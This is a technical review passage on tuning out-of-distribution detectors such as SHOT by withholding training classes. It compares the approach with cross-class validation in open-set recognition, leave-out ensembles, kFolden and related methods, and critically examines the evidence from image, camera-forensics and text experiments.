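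Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, propose a procedure for withholding classes from every parent group. They designed it to evaluate detectors, not tune them, but a developer can use the same splits with SHOT. From each parent group of $N_i$ classes, the procedure withholds $\lfloor pN_i \rfloor$ at random, where $p$ is the chosen share and the brackets mean rounding down. It then divides the withheld classes into folds so that each class appears in only one fold and every fold includes classes from every parent group.

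They argue that a split which ignores the class hierarchy can make detection look too easy. If the known classes include cocker spaniels and labradors, birds are easy to detect as unknown and huskies are hard, so a test with only birds would overestimate how well the detector works.

CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, so $p = 0.25$ withholds one of each, with 1.5 animals rounded down to one. The rounding matters more on CIFAR-100, where every group has five classes. Any share below 20% withholds nothing, so the smallest possible $M$ is 20, one from each group. A developer who wants $M = 10$ would have to take one class from half of the groups in each draw and alternate between the halves.

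The procedure also guards against flagging ID images as OOD. If a class called "dog" contains several breeds and one is missing from the training images, the detector may flag that breed even though dogs are a known class. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues therefore divide the ID images so that every fold contains every subclass. In SHOT, the developer should do the same when reserving ID images for tuning.

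To test the framework, they compared eight detectors on 100 repeated random splits and checked whether ten runs of their cross-validation found the same significant differences. With AUROC and a significance level of 0.1, a difference found in the repeated splits also appeared in 8.9 of the ten runs on average. This supports using a modest number of well-planned splits instead of 100 random ones. The test provides little evidence about the hierarchy, because only one of the eleven pairs of ID and OOD data used hierarchical splits.

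This conflicts somewhat with the result of Vyas and colleagues, whose semantic splits also divided each group's classes among the splits and did worse. Both results can be right, because close relatives make a demanding test of near-OOD detection, while preparing for scenes and textures may require more distant examples. If a developer expects new members of known groups, such as new species on a wildlife camera, hierarchical splits suit the task. If whole new kinds of object are likely, some draws should remove whole groups. When neither is clear, the developer can use both kinds of draw and report the AUROC for each, since a single average would hide a failure on one of them.

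### Repeats and near-duplicate classes

Because $M$ seems to matter little and the rule for choosing it has no clear benefit, a developer can reasonably fix $M$ at 10 to 20% of the classes and use the compute for more draws. For example, randomly splitting the CIFAR-10 classes into pairs ($M = 2$) twice gives ten variants and withholds every class twice, usually with a different partner each time.

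Three draws, as on ImageNet-200, are too few to settle small differences. If the AUROC gap between two parameter settings has a standard deviation of 1 point across draws, the standard error of the mean gap is 0.58 points with three draws and 0.32 with ten. The developer should compare the settings on the same draws and report the spread. Some inputs need more draws. Vyas and colleagues found that FPR95 on Gaussian noise for a CIFAR-10 network averaged 27.09% over five random partitions, with a standard deviation of 40.02 points, so a single partition could have given a very misleading estimate.

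Developers should group near-duplicate classes before the first draw, so that each draw withholds all of them or none. ImageNet, for example, has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses". If a developer withholds only one, the variant trains on pictures of the same objects that the detector is supposed to flag. AUROC for the withheld class will be close to 50% whatever the parameters, and any setting that improves it probably does so by flagging known objects.

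A label hierarchy is an unreliable way to find such pairs. *ProHOC* (2025) notes that in one ImageNet hierarchy, analog and digital clocks are siblings despite looking different, while laptops and computer keyboards look alike but are far apart. The full network is a better guide. The developer can list the pairs of classes it most often confuses on reserved images, or average each class's features and look for averages that are nearly the same. Huang and Li use such averages to group classes when no hierarchy is available.

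The developer should merge two classes as duplicates only if a careful person could not tell them apart. Deer and horses should stay separate even if the network often confuses them, because a person can distinguish them and the detector should catch an unfamiliar animal that resembles a familiar one. The developer should decide which classes to merge before looking at any tuning results, since dropping the hardest classes afterwards would raise the average AUROC without improving the detector.

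## Whether the network has to be retrained

Training the variant networks accounts for nearly all of SHOT's compute, so it matters whether they are necessary. Long before SHOT, researchers in open-set recognition withheld classes to set rejection thresholds, usually without retraining a network. In open-set recognition, a classifier either assigns an input to a known class or rejects it as "unknown".

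### Cross-class validation

Jain, Scheirer and Boult described cross-class validation in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (2014). It extends ordinary cross-validation, which leaves some examples out of training and tests on them, by also leaving out whole classes. On MNIST, they trained on six of the ten digits and added up to four unseen digits to the test. A support vector machine (SVM), which draws boundaries between classes in feature space, labels about 98% of the digits correctly when trained on all ten. Its accuracy dropped sharply once unseen digits appeared.

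Jain and colleagues used this method to evaluate classifiers, not to tune them. They set the SVM's own parameters by ordinary five-fold cross-validation on known classes, and took the rejection threshold from a formula. For a single classifier that recognises every class it trained on, the formula is

$$\delta = 0.5\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{2t}{t + e}}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of classes in training and $e$ the number in the test. Six digits in training and ten in the test give a threshold of 0.067. The difficulty is that $e$ includes the unknown classes, and a developer rarely knows how many there will be. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, make the same objection.

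*Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) proposes a similar evaluation called Leave-P-Class-Out. It lists every combination of $P$ classes and works through them in random order without repeats. Choosing two of ten classes gives 45 combinations, which is manageable for a classifier that trains in seconds.

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, recommend cross-class validation for tuning. Their classifier surrounds selected training examples with regions in which the probability of belonging to the class falls with distance from the example. It labels an input "unknown" if the highest probability is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer leaves out some classes in each fold and balances accuracy on the remaining classes against rejection of the ones left out.

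Mendes Júnior and colleagues went further in 2017 and treated half of the known classes as unknown during the parameter search. Their classifier finds the training example nearest to an input, then the nearest example of any other class, and divides the first distance by the second. A ratio near 1 means the input is about equally close to two classes, so the classifier rejects inputs whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

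Geng and Chen applied this scheme to most of the methods they compared. Suppose there are ten known classes with 100 examples each. They put 60 examples of each class in the training set and keep the other 40 for the final test. Within the training set, they treat five classes as known and five as unknown, and fit the classifier to 36 examples of each known class. They then score each candidate set of parameters twice, first on the other 24 examples of each known class, and then on those examples together with all 60 from each unknown class. They keep the parameters with the best compromise between the two scores.

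Geng and Chen's grid for the SVM of Jain and colleagues combines 11 × 12 SVM settings with seven thresholds, for a total of 924 combinations. Only the 132 SVM settings need a new fit, which is practical because each fit trains a light classifier on existing features.

Whether such a refit fully removes a class depends on where the features come from. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues used histograms of oriented gradients, which a fixed formula computes from the image. These features involve no training, so an SVM fitted without a class had no trace of it. Rudd and colleagues used features from a deep network. If that network has trained on the class, refitting the light classifier removes the class only from the last step.

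### How new the idea was in 2026

Mondal and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the only earlier attempt to tune OOD detectors without a chosen OOD set used images of Gaussian noise. That claim is defensible if it covers only detectors added to an already trained network, such as ReAct and VRA, but it is misleading as a history of tuning on withheld classes, which open-set researchers had been doing for about a decade.

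Some of those researchers also used neural networks. *Distribution Networks for Open Set Learning* (2018) moves a few classes from the training set to the validation set. It then measures how well a model separates the classes using a threshold for each class, so that validation matches test conditions.

*On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* (2021) comes closer to SHOT. Open-world recognition means detecting unknown classes and later learning them. Because a developer has no images of unknown classes on which to set parameters, the paper uses some of the initial classes in their place. In its example, five of the eleven initial classes train the first network, four arrive later as new classes to learn, and two act as unknown. The developer first sets the parameters that affect learning, then those that affect the detection of unknown classes, and repeats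 the procedure over several splits.

SHOT's contribution is therefore narrower than "the first general framework" that Mondal and colleagues aimed for. They applied the idea to detectors that reshape a network's features, trained a new network for every draw, and tested the result on a standard benchmark. But they did not compare their variants with a substitute that needs less computation, so their results do not show that retraining was necessary.

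### Eighteen camera models and three ways of tuning

The closest experiment comes from forensics. Mendes Júnior, Bondi and colleagues (2019), in *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification*, tried to identify which camera model took a photograph, or to answer "unknown". They used 13,000 photographs from 18 known camera models in the Dresden Image Database. They took the unknown test models from two other collections, one with 35 models and one with more than 250.

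They trained a small convolutional network on all 18 known models. Three of its layers each supplied a set of features, and two fixed formulas supplied another two sets. They combined these five feature sets with 12 classifiers and tuned each combination in three ways:

- Under Closed, the search used only the 18 known models, with none acting as unknown.
- Under Open, nine known models trained the classifier and the other nine acted as unknown. The final classifier then trained on all 18.
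- Under NetOpen, all 18 models acted as known, and the remaining Dresden models, which the network had never met, acted as unknown.

Open withholds classes without retraining the network, which had already trained on the nine camera models treated as unknown. NetOpen uses classes that are new to the network, but it needs photographs from extra camera models.

The main measure was normalised accuracy, which averages the share of known-camera photographs that the classifier labels correctly and the share of unknown-camera photographs that it rejects. The best combination under each protocol was:

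| Protocol | Best combination | Known, labelled correctly | Unknown, rejected | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | SVM of Jain and colleagues, next-to-last layer | 0.864 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| Closed | SSVM, another SVM variant, next-to-last layer | 0.874 | 0.725 | 0.799 |
| NetOpen | softmax threshold, last layer | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.785 |

Mendes Júnior and colleagues also compared Open and NetOpen on six performance measures for every combination of classifier and feature set. Open won 188 of the 360 comparisons and NetOpen won 172. They concluded that tuning does not require classes new to the network, so a developer can use the protocol that takes less computation. Their explanation is that the network's features for unfamiliar cameras are about as distinct as its features for cameras it has trained on. They left a closer study of those features to future work.

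### Why the camera results are weak evidence

The three best scores come from different classifiers and features, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of the protocol alone. Each is also the highest of 60 scores. If 60 equally good combinations had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would score about 0.023 above their average, which is close to Open's 0.028 lead over Closed.

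Closed came second in the table of best scores, but Mendes Júnior and colleagues report that it tended to do worst overall. A single combination can also fail badly. The softmax threshold gave NetOpen its best score with features from the last layer, but under Open, with features from the next-to-last layer, it rejected every photograph, known or unknown, for a normalised accuracy of 0.50.

The 360 comparisons are more useful because they match each combination with itself, but they come out almost even, with Open winning 188. If they were independent coin tosses, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of 9.5, so 188 is within one standard deviation of the 180 expected by chance. The count is even less precise than that because the comparisons share networks, photographs and closely related measures. NetOpen's wins were larger, with an average improvement of about 10.5%, compared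 with 7.8% for Open's. Over all 360 comparisons, NetOpen has an average advantage of about 0.9%.

Of the 360 comparisons, 144 cannot show whether the network has to be retrained. They use two of the five feature sets, which come from fixed formulas and so do not depend on what the network was trained on. The published count does not separate these comparisons from the other 216.

The protocols differ in the number of known classes used for tuning as well as in the network's training. Open tunes a classifier with nine known classes and then applies the parameters to one with 18, while NetOpen tunes with 18 throughout. A clean test would train a second network on nine camera models, treat the other nine as unknown, and compare the result with Open on the same split. Mendes Júnior and colleagues did not train such a network.

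Cameras may also be an unusually favourable case. A network that identifies cameras relies on faint traces left by lenses and image processing, and the same kinds of traces may distinguish cameras that were not in its training data. The features that separate deer from horses may be more specific to the training classes.

The study gives some support to using example unknowns to tune parameters instead of training on them. Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained two binary classifiers to separate the 18 known camera models from the extra Dresden models. Both accepted every test photograph from the known cameras, but they rejected at most 0.24% of those from unknown cameras. The SVM of Jain and colleagues, tuned with the same extra models, accepted 88.1% of the photographs from known cameras and rejected 70.6% of those from unknown cameras.

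### What a network retains of a withheld class

A CIFAR-10 network trained on deer has learned to tell them from horses. For a deer photograph, the training loss is $-\log p_{\text{deer}}$, and its slope with respect to the horse logit is $p_{\text{horse}}$. This slope is positive whenever the network gives horse any probability, so training pushes the horse logit down. A network that never trained on deer hasn't learned to lower the horse logit for them, so a deer may produce a large one, as an unfamiliar animal would.

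Withholding a class by removing its logit from the full network, without retraining, can make that class look much easier to detect than one the network was never trained on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full network gives a deer photograph logits of 9 for deer, 3 for horse, 2 for dog and 0 for the other classes. With the deer logit removed, the photograph's energy is −3.5. A truck photograph with a logit of 9 for truck and 0 for the other classes has an energy of −9.0, so the two are easy to separate. A network trained without deer might give the same deer photograph a logit of 7 for horse and 0 for the other classes. Its energy would then be −7.0, much closer to the truck's.

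If a tuning task is too easy, good and bad parameters score almost the same on it. For example, if the AUROC is 99.8% at one ReAct ceiling and 99.9% at another, the choice between them depends on noise, even though they may perform very differently on classes that are new to the network.

ReAct, VRA and PLF have a further problem because they apply the same function to every feature. In the formula of Xu and colleagues, the best function depends on how common each feature value is in ID and OOD data. The full network was trained on both deer and trucks, so the overall distribution of feature values is probably similar for both. If so, the two densities nearly cancel and the formula gives $g(z) \approx z$, which means no reshaping. Deer photographs therefore provide little information about the feature values that an unfamiliar animal would produce.

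The familiarity hypothesis, which Dietterich and Guyer proposed in 2022, suggests the same conclusion. It holds that networks detect unknown inputs by the absence of features learned for known classes, rather than by the presence of new features. A deer strongly activates the full network's deer features, but the network has no features specific to an animal it was not trained on. A detector tuned on the full network's responses to deer may therefore learn a different pattern from the one that new animals produce in use.

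This argument is strongest for networks that separate their training classes well, but it does not prove that the selected parameters will be bad. ReAct has only one parameter, so a rough guide may be enough to find a reasonable ceiling.

### Cheaper routes for large networks

A developer who lacks the resources to train a full variant for each draw could instead store the full network's features for the remaining classes and fit only a new last layer to them. For a ResNet-18 with eight remaining classes, this means training 4,104 parameters instead of about 11 million. Some open-set methods already have this structure. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), for example, trains a lightweight classifier on the output of an encoder and rejects inputs whose highest probability is below a threshold.

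Retraining only the last layer changes the logits but not the features, so it makes no difference to KNN, which never uses the last layer. For ReAct, ASH, VRA and PLF, the energy changes, but the values that the detector reshapes still come from a network trained on the withheld classes. Retraining only the last layer saves a lot of computation because it leaves the layers that produce the features unchanged, but those are the layers where it matters most to remove the influence of the withheld classes.

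The developer can go further by retraining the last block of layers. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR, the last of the four main blocks accounts for about a quarter of the computation. The developer can store the output of the first three blocks, then train the fourth block and a new last layer from random weights. The first three blocks have trained on the withheld classes, but they mostly respond to edges and textures that many classes share. If training crops or flips pictures at random, the developer has to store the outputs for several versions of each picture or run the first three blocks again.

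Another option is to train complete variants of a smaller network and transfer the detector's parameters as percentiles. The advantage is that these variants have never trained on the withheld classes. ReAct's 90th percentile carried over from a ResNet-50 to a MobileNet-v2, but the transfer is riskier for PLF.

Neither of the 2026 papers on SHOT tests these shortcuts. A developer can test one with a few full variants:

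1. Choose two draws and train a full variant for each.
2. Build the cheaper version for the same two draws.
3. Score the same twenty parameter settings on the full variants and on the cheaper versions.
4. Take the setting that the cheaper versions select and look up its AUROC on the full variants.

If that AUROC is within, say, half a percentage point of the best setting's, the developer can reasonably use the shortcut for the other draws. If it is several points lower, the shortcut has probably made the task too easy. The AUROC itself matters less than the ranking, since the settings can still fall in the right order on an easier task.

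Before training any full variants, the developer can compare the plain energy score's AUROC on the withheld classes with its AUROC on a public near-OOD set. If it is 99% on deer and ships but 87% on CIFAR-100, the network probably still recognises the withheld classes, so their images are poor stand-ins for images of unknown classes.

### Pretrained networks that have already met the class

Many developers now take a network that someone else has pretrained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it on their own classes, instead of starting from random weights. A class removed from the fine-tuning data may still be in the pretraining data.

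Suppose a wildlife-camera network that classifies forty species was pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Red fox is an ImageNet class, so a variant fine-tuned without foxes starts with weights that can already recognise them. Roe deer are not an ImageNet class, although some may appear in the background of other pictures. If a draw withholds both species, the network has therefore already been trained to label only one of them.

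Mondal and Sundaramoorthi write that any part of the training data can serve as OOD data in SHOT if it is OOD to the data left in training, and that withheld classes clearly satisfy this. "Clearly" is too strong for their radio data, because most possible choices of withheld classes leave recordings of the same transmitters in training. The claim is weaker still for a pretrained network, because the training data then includes the pretraining data, which the developer may never have seen.

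Earlier results give an idea of how large the effect could be. In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported that a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, reached an AUROC of more than 96% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, up from a previous best of 85%. ImageNet-21k contains many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10, so part of the gain may come from pretraining on the "unknown" classes. The rest may come from better features in general, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

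A class that appeared in pretraining can still be suitable for tuning. The full network starts from the same pretrained weights, so its pretraining may also have included many of the unknowns it will encounter. A withheld fox is a fair substitute for the unfamiliar animals on the wildlife camera if most of them will be species that ImageNet covers. If most will be species that ImageNet lacks, the fox is a poor substitute, because the detector will have been tuned on an easier task. The withheld classes should be about as likely as the future unknowns to have appeared in pretraining.

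Variants of a fine-tuned network should start from the same pretrained weights as the full network and go through the same fine-tuning without the withheld classes. They should not start from the finished full network, because it has already been fine-tuned on those classes. Repeating the pretraining would make the variants differ from the full network in more than the withheld classes, and for a large model it usually takes far more compute than fine-tuning.

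If the pretraining classes are public, the developer can sort the withheld classes by whether pretraining covered them and compute the AUROC for each group. A large gap means that a single average would overstate how well the detector catches unfamiliar species. The developer can then weight the groups by how often each kind of unknown is likely to appear, or tune on the uncovered group alone if missing a new species would be especially harmful.

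This check is much harder when the model was pretrained on undisclosed web data. The developer can use classes that did not exist when the pretraining data was collected, such as a product released afterwards, or pictures of objects that have never been online. There may be too few such classes to tune on, but even a handful can show whether the detector rates them as less likely to be out-of-distribution than the withheld classes.

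## Training the network itself on the withheld classes

In SHOT, the withheld classes affect only the detector's parameters. A developer can instead train the network itself to be uncertain about those classes. If it also becomes uncertain about other unfamiliar inputs, even a simple score can detect them. Researchers tried this several years before SHOT, first with images and then with text.

### Five networks with different unknowns

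The 2018 leave-out ensemble of Vyas and colleagues randomly splits the classes into five equal groups and trains five networks, each of which treats a different group as OOD. On CIFAR-10, one network might learn to label eight classes while treating deer and ship as OOD.

The training loss uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability. With eight classes, it reaches its maximum of 2.08 when all eight get the same. The loss is

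$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|X_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{in}}} \log p_y(x) + \beta \max\big(m + \bar H_{\text{in}} - \bar H_{\text{out}},\ 0\big)$$

Here $X_{\text{in}}$ is the set of ID images, $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class, and $\bar H_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{out}}$ are the average entropies on ID and withheld images. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term, and $m$ is a margin of 0.4.

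The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is a penalty that is zero once the average entropy of the withheld images is at least 0.4 above that of the ID images. If the ID average is 0.1, the withheld images need an average of only 0.5. An 80/20 split between two classes has about that entropy, so the network can still give a deer an 80% probability of being a horse. Vyas and colleagues added the margin because raising the entropy without limit led to overfitting.

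### Combining the five scores

In use, every image passes through all five networks. The system labels the image by averaging their probabilities, counting zero for any class withheld from a network. To judge whether the image is in-distribution, it subtracts each network's entropy from its highest probability and averages the five results. A high average means the image is in-distribution.

This example uses invented numbers and only the highest probability from each network. A deer photograph might get 0.95 from each of the four networks trained on deer and 0.15 from the one that was not, for an average of 0.79. An unfamiliar animal might get 0.30 from all five. The one uncertain network lowers the deer's average, but not enough to confuse the deer with the unfamiliar animal.

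Using more networks reduces the influence of the uncertain network but takes more computation. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and the iSUN scenes as OOD data, FPR95 was 32.37% with three networks, 22.95% with five, 28.71% with ten and 23.85% with twenty. Detection did not improve beyond five networks, although classification accuracy rose from 80.01% to 82.33%.

The system also uses two techniques from ODIN, a detector that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature before applying softmax, and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the network more confident. The pixel changes tend to raise confidence more for ID images than for OOD ones. Removing them increased the leave-out ensemble's FPR95 on iSUN from 22.95% to 53.51%, and removing the temperature increased it to 38.57%. Including entropy in the final score didn't help, since the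 highest probability alone gave 22.71%.

### Better than ODIN on photographs, worse on noise

Vyas and colleagues compared the ensemble with ODIN on two architectures, a DenseNet and a wide residual network. Each cell below gives ODIN's FPR95 in per cent, followed by the ensemble's. The object images come from TinyImageNet and the scene images from LSUN, both resized to match CIFAR.

| ID data and network | Objects | Scenes | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
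|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 7.50 → 2.93 | 3.80 → 0.77 | 0.00 → 2.61 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual | 25.50 → 2.94 | 17.60 → 0.88 | 0.00 → 16.39 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 44.30 → 20.52 | 44.00 → 16.23 | 0.50 → 79.73 | 0.20 → 38.52 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual | 55.90 → 24.53 | 56.50 → 16.53 | 0.10 → 99.90 | 1.00 → 98.26 |

The ensemble did better than ODIN on every set of objects and scenes, including cropped versions of the same two datasets. But it used five networks, while ODIN used one. Vyas and colleagues did not test an ensemble of five ordinary networks, so some of the improvement may come from averaging.

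Vyas and colleagues also used real OOD data, from iSUN, to choose the method's settings and to decide, after each pass through the training data, which version of a network to keep. iSUN and LSUN both consist of scenes, so using iSUN probably helped on the LSUN test. The researchers acknowledge that needing an OOD dataset is a limitation.

The choice of loss made a large difference on iSUN. Training the networks to put withheld images in an extra "unknown" class gave an AUROC of 68.96% and a classification accuracy of 54.18%. Increasing the entropy gap without limit gave 88.26% and 72.99%, while increasing it only up to a margin gave 95.69% and 80.01%. The settings were also chosen using iSUN, so the best result is probably somewhat optimistic, but the differences between the losses are too large to dismiss.

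With CIFAR-100 and the wide residual network, the ensemble accepted 99.9% of uniform noise images at the usual threshold, compared with 0.1% for ODIN. Its AUROC on the same images was still 83.44%, which could happen if nearly all the noise images scored just above the lowest 5% of ID images, and so passed the threshold, but below most of the others. A stricter threshold would reject much of the noise, but also many more ID images.

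Results on noise also depended on how the classes were divided. Over five new random partitions, the same network's FPR95 on uniform noise averaged 47.67%, with a standard deviation of 47.19 points. That is close to the largest possible spread for values between 0% and 100%, so the network must have caught nearly all the noise with some partitions and almost none with others. On resized objects, its FPR95 averaged 29.84%, still well below ODIN's 55.90%, with a standard deviation of 5.12 points.

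A likely cause is that the loss applies only to photographs. It makes the networks less certain about withheld photographs but does not constrain their output on noise, and success on near-OOD inputs need not carry over to far-OOD inputs. Using iSUN to select the networks could not correct this, because iSUN contains no noise. A developer could add noise images to the OOD half of each training batch with almost no extra work. Vyas and colleagues did not try this, and it might still leave other kinds of far-OOD input undetected.

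### kFolden and text classification

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *kFolden*, applied a similar idea to text. For a task with $k$ classes, they train $k$ sub-models and withhold a different class from each. A sub-model has outputs only for the other $k-1$ classes. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, u), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, u) = \log(k-1) - H(p)$$

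where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the visible classes. The second term applies to texts from the withheld class. It measures how far the sub-model's probabilities $p$ are from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every visible class the same probability. Because $\log(k-1)$ is constant, reducing this term means raising the entropy $H(p)$. There is no margin at which the pressure stops, so the weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, has to keep it in check.

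For example, suppose a news classifier has the classes World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The sub-model trained without Sports produces only three probabilities, so the system inserts a zero in the Sports position before averaging the four sub-models' probabilities.

Ideally, three sub-models give a sports story a 100% probability of Sports, while the fourth gives each of its classes a third. The average is then 75% for Sports and about 8% for each of the others. For a story on an unknown topic, every sub-model ideally gives each of its classes a third, so the average is 25% for each of the four classes, and the highest probability is 50 percentage points lower than for the sports story.

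As described, the method needs at least three classes. With two, each sub-model has only one output, which softmax always sets to 100%, so the average is 50% for each class regardless of the text. But Li and colleagues report results with two known topics, so their code probably differs from their description.

kFolden was tested on both semantic shift and what its paper calls non-semantic shift, where the texts have the same broad labels as the training data but come from different subtopics or sources. This is close to covariate shift. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on six of the datasets. The ordinary ensemble has as many models as kFolden but withholds no classes.

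| Dataset | Shift | One model | Ordinary ensemble | kFolden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20Newsgroups-6S | non-semantic | 57.41 | 58.00 | 58.35 |
| AGNews-EXT | non-semantic | 52.75 | 53.91 | 53.87 |
| Yahoo-AGNews-five | non-semantic | 84.98 | 85.01 | 85.61 |
| Reuters, 7 known topics | semantic | 67.37 | 69.31 | 69.70 |
| AGNews-FL | semantic | 65.52 | 65.81 | 66.29 |
| AGNews-FM | semantic | 82.53 | 82.85 | 83.61 |

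The ordinary ensemble is the control that the 2018 image study lacked. It accounts for nearly two-thirds of kFolden's improvement over a single model. Withholding classes added an average of 0.54 points under semantic shift and 0.30 under non-semantic shift. Li and colleagues expected the larger gain under semantic shift because withheld classes simulate new classes. Both gains are small, and the published figures include no measure of spread across runs.

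kFolden's advantage was more consistent with the Mahalanobis distance as the score, and it beat the ordinary ensemble on all six datasets by 0.33 to 1.62 points. Like the image study, this one used real OOD data for validation, here to choose thresholds and temperatures.

### One network instead of several

Vyas and colleagues suggested that their five networks could share most of their layers to save computation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed such a system in *Split-Ensemble*. It starts as one network and splits into branches during training, while pruning removes enough filters to keep the total computation close to the original network's.

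Each branch learns to label one group of similar classes and treats all other classes as OOD. With CIFAR-100 in five groups of 20, a branch has 20 class outputs and one OOD output. For an image from another group, the training target is 1% for each class and 80% for the OOD output. With two groups, putting 100% on the OOD output instead lowered classification accuracy from 77.7% to 71.0% and AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 78.1% to 76.0%. With five groups, both measures fell by less than one point.

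On CIFAR-10, Split-Ensemble improved AUROC over a single network on all six photographic OOD sets, by about three points on average. On CIFAR-100, the average for those six sets was 83.4% for the single network and 83.3% for Split-Ensemble. All of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from noise, where AUROC rose from 59.2% to 88.3% for uniform noise and from 40.6% to 63.1% for Gaussian noise. Split-Ensemble was therefore better at ranking noise below ID images, but at the usual threshold it still accepted 95.0% of the uniform noise and 99.6% of the Gaussian noise.

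Episodic training avoids fixed groups. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, trained a single network in thousands of short rounds called episodes, and redrew the classes treated as unknown for each one. In one experiment with six known CIFAR-10 classes, each episode treated two as unknown and trained the network to label the other four, with a loss that raised the entropy of its predictions on images of those two.

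There are only fifteen ways to choose two classes from six, so over 10,000 episodes each pair serves as the unknown classes hundreds of times. The network also learns to label those same classes in other episodes. It should therefore give "deer" a high probability for an image of a deer when "deer" is among the possible answers, and spread probability evenly across the answers when it is not. In SHOT, by contrast, a variant never trains on its withheld classes.

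With a ResNet-18, the entropy loss raised AUROC modestly, from 83.12% to 83.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.06% to 82.12% on miniImageNet. An ordinary softmax classifier reached 78.90% and 76.65%, so most of the total improvement came from other changes, mainly classifying images by their distance to a learned centre for each class.

Later work adapted episodes to other problems. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023), which recognises targets in radar images, redraws the known and unknown classes in every episode. *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) gives each episode's classifier an extra output for unknown classes and uses an adversarial loss to push unknown examples away from known ones.

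In *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address a problem that withheld classes alone do not cover. Their classifier has to reject new classes while still accepting known ones in an unfamiliar style, such as drawings when it was trained on photographs. They note that detectors often reject everything in the new style, including known classes.

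In its simplest form, their method splits the training data by both style and class. One step might train on photographs of dogs and drawings of horses, and the next on drawings of dogs and photographs of horses. The combined update favours weights where improving on one mixture also helps with the other. No class is treated as unknown. The method is meant to keep the boundaries around known classes from overfitting to one style or one set of classes.

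### What changes when the network trains on withheld classes

The methods differ in how much of the system the withheld classes determine and how much computation each input needs afterwards:

| Method | Set with withheld classes | Networks run per input | Change in ID accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT | one to seven detector parameters | 1 | none |
| Leave-out ensemble, DenseNet | the weights of five networks | 5 | −0.5 on CIFAR-10, +2.4 on CIFAR-100 |
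| kFolden, RoBERTa | the weights of $k$ models | $k$ | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Split-Ensemble, ResNet-18 | the weights of one branched network | 1 | +0.8 on CIFAR-10, +1.8 on CIFAR-100 |
| Episodic training by Liu and colleagues | the weights of one network | 1 | 0 to +0.2 |

The last row compares the same network with and without the entropy loss, while the others compare each system with a single ordinary network. Much of kFolden's gain in accuracy comes from averaging, since it beat an ordinary ensemble by only 0.35 to 1.38 points. SHOT leaves accuracy unchanged. Mondal and colleagues measured 95.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for all five detectors with every tuning method they tested.

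Neither approach clearly takes less computation to train. Five leave-out networks take about as much as five full trainings, because each trains on both the ID and the withheld images. Ten SHOT variants with two CIFAR-10 classes withheld take about as much as eight. The difference is larger in use, because the leave-out ensemble runs five networks on every image and computes a gradient for each to find the pixel changes. For a system that processes millions of images, this extra computation soon outweighs any saving in training. kFolden becomes impractical with many classes, since it would need 1,000 sub-models for ImageNet-1K.

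Overfitting is a greater danger when millions of weights can adapt to the withheld classes. Bisgin and colleagues provide evidence of this from their three ImageNet splits. They trained networks to give all known classes equal probabilities on images of the negative classes, as kFolden does with withheld classes. The table gives AUROCs in per cent with the highest logit as the score, first for ordinary training and then for training with the negative classes. All the test images were new.

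| Known classes | Negative classes | AUROC on negative classes | AUROC on unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| all dogs | other four-legged animals | 85.96 → 99.62 | 96.93 → 97.92 |
| 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 73.15 → 92.44 | 85.17 → 82.92 |
| mixed groups | the same mixed groups | 72.02 → 91.46 | 83.60 → 83.41 |

Training improved detection of the negative classes by 14 to 19 points. On unknown classes, which were absent from training, it helped slightly in one split and hurt in the other two. Classification accuracy also fell by 1.9 points in the second split and 1.4 in the third. With the highest softmax probability as the score, however, training improved detection of the unknown classes in all three splits, by 3.3 to 8.5 points, so some of what the networks learned carried over. Still, a developer who tested only on the negative classes would greatly overestimate the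 improvement on unknown ones.

SHOT is less exposed to this problem because it fits so few parameters. But the published results do not show whether it avoids the failure on noise, because the OpenOOD test sets contain no noise images. Mondal and colleagues did not compare SHOT with any method that trains the network on withheld classes, so there is no direct evidence about whether tuning a detector on those classes or training the network on them detects more out-of-distribution inputs.

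A developer can combine the two approaches but needs separate classes for each. A leave-out network has already learned to be uncertain about its withheld classes, so a detector tuned on them would face too easy a task. With CIFAR-100, the developer could train each variant to label 80 classes and be uncertain about ten, then tune the detector on the remaining ten. The full network would need the same kind of training, with its own examples of unknown classes. Otherwise, its features might differ too much from the variants' for the detector's parameters to transfer.

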